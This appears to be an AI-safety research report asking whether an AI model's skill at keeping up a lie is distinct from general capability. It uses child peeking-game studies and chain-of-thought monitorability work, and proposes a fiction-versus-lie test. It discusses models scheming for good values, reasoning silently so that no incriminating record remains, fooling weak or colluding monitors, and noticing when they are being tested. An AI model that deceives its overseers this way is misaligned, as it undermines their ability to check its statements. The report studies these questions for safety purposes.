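Lie maintenance could be separate from general ability in three ways. People or models that do equally well on unrelated tasks might differ in how well they keep up a lie, consistently across repeated tests. Practice at lying might improve lying more than it improves anything else. Lying might also have its own internal mechanism, some part of a brain or a model that is active during a lie but not during honest speech or storytelling.

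Lie maintenance could be separate from general ability in three ways: people of equal general ability could differ in it, practice could improve it without improving much else, or it could have its own mechanism. Evidence for one of these does not establish the others. A calm person may keep up lies better than an equally clever nervous one, even if practice would help neither. Someone who memorises the capitals of Africa gets better at naming them and at little else, but uses the same memory as for any other list. Blinking at a puff of air has its own mechanism, a reflex, but people differ little in how well they do it.

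Researchers could look for a separate mechanism for maintaining lies by switching off parts of a model's network one at a time. If switching off one part made the model's lies inconsistent but left its fiction and honest reports intact, that would be good evidence of such a mechanism. Finding a signal of lying in the model's internal activity is weaker evidence. Cooney and colleagues' best internal detector could partly tell lies from truthful answers, but it may have detected that the model represented the statement as false, which would also happen in a model that lies badly.

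For a model that schemes with good intentions, how it responds to training matters most. If practice during training makes its later lies more coherent, developers have a problem even if the model uses the same mechanisms to write novels.

### Children who deny peeking at a toy

Psychologists often study early lying with a guessing game. An adult asks a child not to peek at a hidden toy, leaves the room, and comes back and asks whether the child peeked. The adult then asks what the toy is. A child who peeked and denied it has to pretend not to know, so the second question tests whether the child can keep up the lie.

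The psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee played this game with young children. Many of those who peeked denied it, and most of those who lied then gave themselves away. In an example from Trum in the *McGill Reporter*, a child denies looking, guesses that the toy is a red dog, and explains, "Because I saw it!"

*Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three* (Jarrett, 2013) describes a peeking game that Angela Evans and Kang Lee played with 65 two- and three-year-olds. About 80% of the children peeked. When asked whether they had, about a quarter of the two-year-olds lied, compared with 90% of the children older than 43 months. But 76% of the liars then gave themselves away by naming the toy. According to Trum, older children learn to feign ignorance or to tell another lie that explains how they know.

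Children therefore start telling lies before they can keep them up. This shows that the two abilities differ, but it is weak evidence that lie maintenance is separate from general ability, because nearly all abilities improve at these ages. A child who has stopped naming the toy has probably also become better at planning a game and following a long story.

Some early denials may not be lies at all. The University of Portsmouth describes a study that followed 252 toddlers from the age of 18 months and asked them not to look at a toy. Of those who peeked, 27% denied it, but 40% of children falsely confessed to peeking. *Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* suggests that children this young may answer on impulse, so a two-year-old who says "no" and then names the toy may not have been trying to hide anything.

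The number of children who lie also depends on their willingness to do so. *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and Its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors* (Talwar, Lee and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments with a total of 403 children aged three to seven. Most of the children understood what lying was and that they should tell the truth, but many still lied to hide something they had done. Fewer lied if they had promised to tell the truth, almost certainly because the promise made them less willing to lie rather than less skilled at it.

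### What predicts a child's lies

If lie maintenance is a by-product of general ability, measures of general ability should predict it. Psychologists have mostly looked at theory of mind and at executive function, which includes working memory and inhibitory control (holding back an automatic response). The meta-analysis *Theory of mind, executive function, and lying in children* (2021) describes the view that lying is essentially these two abilities in action, and notes that individual studies had produced mixed results.

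In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of 46 months. Three measures predicted how the children's lying developed: inhibitory control, understanding that people want different things, and understanding that people know only what they have had a chance to learn. Working memory did not predict it, and neither did understanding false beliefs, even though a lie is an attempt to create one. These results concern lying in general, so working memory could still matter for keeping up a lie.

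The evidence on keeping a lie up is thinner. In an experiment by Evans, Xu and Lee, four-year-olds with better inhibitory control were better at avoiding semantic leakage, which means saying something that contradicts the lie. This makes sense, since the toy's name comes to mind as soon as the adult asks for it.

In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, Prodan and colleagues (2022) studied 196 children aged nine to eleven and analysed each step of the game separately. Some measures in the table concern how well a child understands the mental processes of comparing, remembering and planning.

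| Step | What it was associated with |
|---|---|
| Peeking | Understanding of mental comparison, parental rejection, family income |
| Lying about it | Understanding of memory and comprehension, mother's education, parental rejection, bilingualism |
| Keeping the lie up | Understanding of decisions that involve planning |

This is some of the best human evidence that keeping a lie up differs from deciding to tell one. But the result for the last step comes from the fewest children, because only those who had peeked and lied could reach it. Some of the pattern could also be due to chance, since testing eight unrelated measures against three outcomes at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false positive on average.

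Even if the pattern is real, it does not separate lie maintenance from general ability. The measure that predicted it concerns planning, which children also use for homework and board games. The predictors also overlap. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six and found a moderate association between false belief understanding and executive function. A link between lying and one of these abilities may therefore partly reflect the other, or some broader ability behind both. To show that lie maintenance varies separately, researchers would need children who match on all these measures but still differ consistently across tests in how well they keep up a lie.

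### Good liars and good lie detectors

Adults' opinions of how well they lie are a poor measure of their skill. Hartwig's guilty suspects, for example, overestimated how often they had fooled the trained interviewers. Someone who calls themselves a good liar may lie often, feel calm about it, or have met few people who checked what they said.

Lying well and catching lies both require working out what the other person knows. If lying depended mainly on understanding other minds, good liars should also be good at detecting lies.

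In the Among Us ratings, reasoning models had a large advantage as impostors but no similar advantage at detecting deception. Something other than understanding the other players probably helped them deceive, though this was not necessarily a talent for lying.

### The case that general capability is enough

A model could learn the component skills of lying from fiction and honest work. To predict the next line of a suspect's alibi in a mystery novel, it has to consider what the suspect said three pages earlier. A coding agent can forge a believable test log because it has read real ones.

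Recent work on unwritten reasoning supports part of this argument. A model that can plan a lie without writing out the plan may leave no record of it in its chain of thought. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's models reason better without a chain of thought when the base model, before reinforcement learning, has a lower perplexity. Some changes to the model's architecture also help.

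Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = e^(-(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_N)/N)

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (December 2026), collected evidence that perplexity correlates strongly with what models can do without writing out their reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better prediction lowers it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

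A model can gain this part of a liar's ability from ordinary pretraining, because lowering its perplexity does not require training it to deceive. The ability would be useful under questioning, when a model that cannot see its earlier reasoning has to work out its story again from the conversation at each turn. A model that can do this silently need not write down anything incriminating. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. But these studies did not question models about a cover story, so they show that one component is improving, not whether lie maintenance improves with it.

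### Correlations across models

More capable models seem to deceive better in games such as Hoodwinked and Among Us, although models that struggled with the work deceived more often in the *LH-Deception* simulation. None of these comparisons tests whether models that stay coherent under questioning also score higher on unrelated tasks. Even a strong correlation would be hard to interpret if the models came from several generations, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. Similarly, across a primary school, children with bigger feet know more words because foot size and vocabulary both grow with age, but the link largely disappears in a class of seven-year-olds. Researchers would therefore learn more from models of about the same general capability.

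A weak correlation could mislead them in the other direction, because a short test of lying is noisy. Psychologists describe a test's noise by its reliability, roughly its correlation with itself when the same subjects take it again. The correlation between two abilities, with the noise removed, is approximately

r_true = r_observed / √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

Suppose the observed correlation between lie maintenance and general capability is 0.60, the lying test has a reliability of 0.64, and the capability test is perfectly reliable. Correcting for the lying test's noise means dividing the correlation by the square root of that test's reliability, which gives 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in lie maintenance that general capability accounts for, which rises from 36% to 56% after the correction. Without it, researchers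 would mistake some of the test's noise for a separate skill.

### Why consistency might be a different matter

Most capability tests count individual successes, but one bad answer can ruin a lie. Models with similar scores on ordinary tests might therefore differ a good deal in how well they maintain a lie.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) show how large such hidden differences can be in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph that aren't steaming, and grouped them into families of four closely related prompts. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related prompts.

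Kelly and colleagues found a sharper contrast across a wider range of models. They compared 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including fast, cheap ones. All 12 scored at least 98.5% on whether they could succeed given several chances, but their scores for consistent success ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%.

These results are a good reason not to use a model's best performances to predict how long it can keep up a lie, but they are not good evidence that doing so is a separate ability. A model that answers each prompt correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would answer four in a row correctly only 89% of the time, so the top models' lower consistency scores need no special explanation. The tasks were also single questions, with no conversation to remember, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which few cover stories depend on. More importantly, this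 sort of reliability would help with honest work, such as accounting, as much as with lying.

Models can also become less accurate without becoming less consistent. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on economics problems, asking each problem five times. Adding an irrelevant detail to the problems lowered accuracy from 55% to 44%, but consistency barely changed, scoring 0.860 without the detail and 0.867 with it, where 1 means the same answer every time. Repeating the same wrong answer would help a liar who has to invent a run time afresh in every copy of a conversation, and it would require no skill at deception.

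A model's control over its chain of thought is better evidence that an ability useful for concealment can change separately from general capability. Researchers measure this control by telling a model how to reason and checking whether its chain of thought follows the instructions. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that larger open-weight models had somewhat better control, but that control decreased with more post-training and more time to reason, both of which usually make a model more capable. Wang and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning can increase control, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the details of its training.

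Models can also gain control over their written reasoning without any practice at lying. According to *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models gained better control when trained on reasoning written by a model that already had it. In the paper's own experiments, models trained to adopt personas that seem harmless produced less revealing reasoning, though they had no practice at concealment or at evading a monitor. So training can change this part of concealment independently of general capability, but the training need not involve deceit.

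Lying still makes demands that ordinary work and fiction mostly don't. The liar has to hold back a true answer that may be in plain view, and the listener may be trying to catch the liar out. A model has usually also been trained to favour honesty, which may pull it towards the truth at each turn. If lie maintenance is a separate skill, it is probably the ability to handle these pressures, since fiction also requires inventing and remembering a story.

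### The fiction-versus-lie test

This report proposes a test that compares the two directly. The same model would defend the same false story once as a lie and once as open fiction, before and after practice. It would go as follows:

1. Researchers write a record of some work and a false story about it. For example, the record contains no test run, and the story is that the tests took forty minutes and two of them failed at first.
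2. In the lying condition, the model tries to convince a questioner who does not know whether the story is true. The instructions permit it to lie and give it a reason to keep going.
3. In the fiction condition, a fresh copy of the model defends the same story, but the model and the questioner both know it is invented. The model has the same record, and the questioner looks just as hard for contradictions.
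4. Judges who do not know the condition mark a conversation as coherent if the answers fit one another, the evidence the questioner can see and what the questioner knows. The model must also make a minimum number of checkable claims, so that it cannot pass by being vague.
5. The model practises lying about other subjects to other questioners, and then repeats both conditions with new stories.

The invented results below show how the comparison would work.

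| Condition | Coherent before practice | Coherent after practice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open fiction | 70% | 72% | 2 points |
| Lying | 55% | 68% | 13 points |

The gain in fiction estimates how much the practice improved storytelling in general. Subtracting it from the gain in lying leaves the lie-specific gain:

(68 - 55) - (72 - 70) = 11 points

Chance could easily produce a difference of this size in a small experiment. If each of the four percentages came from 200 independent conversations, the 95% confidence interval would run from about -2 to 24 points. With 1,000 conversations each, it would run from about 5 to 17 points, which excludes zero.

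If practice at lying raised the model's scores equally in both conditions, from 55% to 68% for lying and from 70% to 83% for fiction, the result would favour general ability. The model would have learned to keep any invented story consistent, with no gain specific to lies. Researchers could confirm this by giving another copy of the model the same amount of practice at fiction. If that copy improved just as much at lying, practising deceit gave the first copy no extra benefit. If practice at lying improved neither score, general ability would remain the simpler explanation, but the practice may also have been too short or too easy.

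A training gain specific to lying would show that training can affect lying separately from other abilities, but not that lying has its own mechanism or that equally capable models differ in their ability to lie before they practise.

### What could confound the test

A change in willingness to lie could look like a change in skill. Suppose that before practice a model is coherent in 55% of the lying conversations and confesses in another 15%, which count as incoherent. After practice it never confesses and is coherent in 68%. Its score has risen by 13 points. But among only the conversations in which it kept lying, coherence rose from 65% (55 out of 85) to 68%, about the same gain as in fiction. Most of the 13-point gain therefore came from its new willingness to lie, so researchers should count confessions separately. Even then, if the model used to confess mainly when the questions became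 hard, leaving those conversations out would make its earlier score look too good.

The model may also suspect that the questioner is part of a test. It may then treat the lying condition as another piece of fiction, and the two conditions will measure the same thing. Current models are likely to suspect a test. The AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Researchers could make the lying condition more realistic by placing it in the middle of an ordinary coding session, but they may not be able to tell whether the model believed it, especially if the model can reason about whether it is being tested without writing anything down.

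The questioner can distort the results too. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks successful chain-of-thought monitoring into five conditions. One is that the monitor catches harm, which can fail because the monitor is weak or colludes with the model. Similarly, a weak questioner would make a clumsy liar look skilled. A questioner built on the same model as the liar might rate its lies as plausible because it would have generated the same ones. Using several questioners from different developers would reduce this problem.

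High scores are hard to compare because a one-point gain can remove a large share of the failures. An improvement in fiction from 97% to 98%, for example, removes a third of them. Researchers should choose stories hard enough that scores in both conditions have room to improve.

### A model that schemes for good values

A model that schemes for good values during a real training run would also become more capable. If it lied better by the end, its developer could not tell whether the scheming or the added capability was responsible. To separate these effects, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks. For one copy, some tasks would reward concealment that protects something its developers value, such as hiding a patient's diagnosis from an employer who has no right to know it. The other copy would handle the same information but have no reason to deceive anyone.

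Suppose both copies improve from 70% to 85% on fiction, while on lying the honest copy improves from 55% to 72% and the scheming copy from 55% to 80%. Ordinary training would then account for 17 points of the scheming copy's 25-point improvement on lying, and scheming for the other 8. Researchers would need several such pairs, because two training runs can also differ by chance.

The stories in the final test should serve a bad purpose, since that is the case developers fear. But the scheming copy might refuse to defend them because its values are good, and a refusal wouldn't show how skilled it is at lying. To prevent this, researchers could first train the same bad goal into both copies, using the same method for the same length of time, and then compare their lies.

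Scheming would be most likely to add skill if the model started out much worse at lying than at fiction. In the invented example, the gap between 55% and 70% leaves room for practice to help. If a model already lies as coherently as it tells stories, there may be little skill specific to lying left to learn. Like any other practice, the scheming would also have to include follow-up questions to add skill.

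The skill must also be one that harmful lies require. A model that gets better at withholding a true answer could use that ability for any purpose. A model that only learns which statements about its values satisfy its trainers may be no better at deceiving a programmer who wants to see a test log.

Even a real advantage might not last. If the next generation of models scored 80% on lying through general capability alone, practice from scheming would have brought the skill forward by one generation. Developers who removed the scheming would gain a generation's time to improve their methods of checking models' statements.
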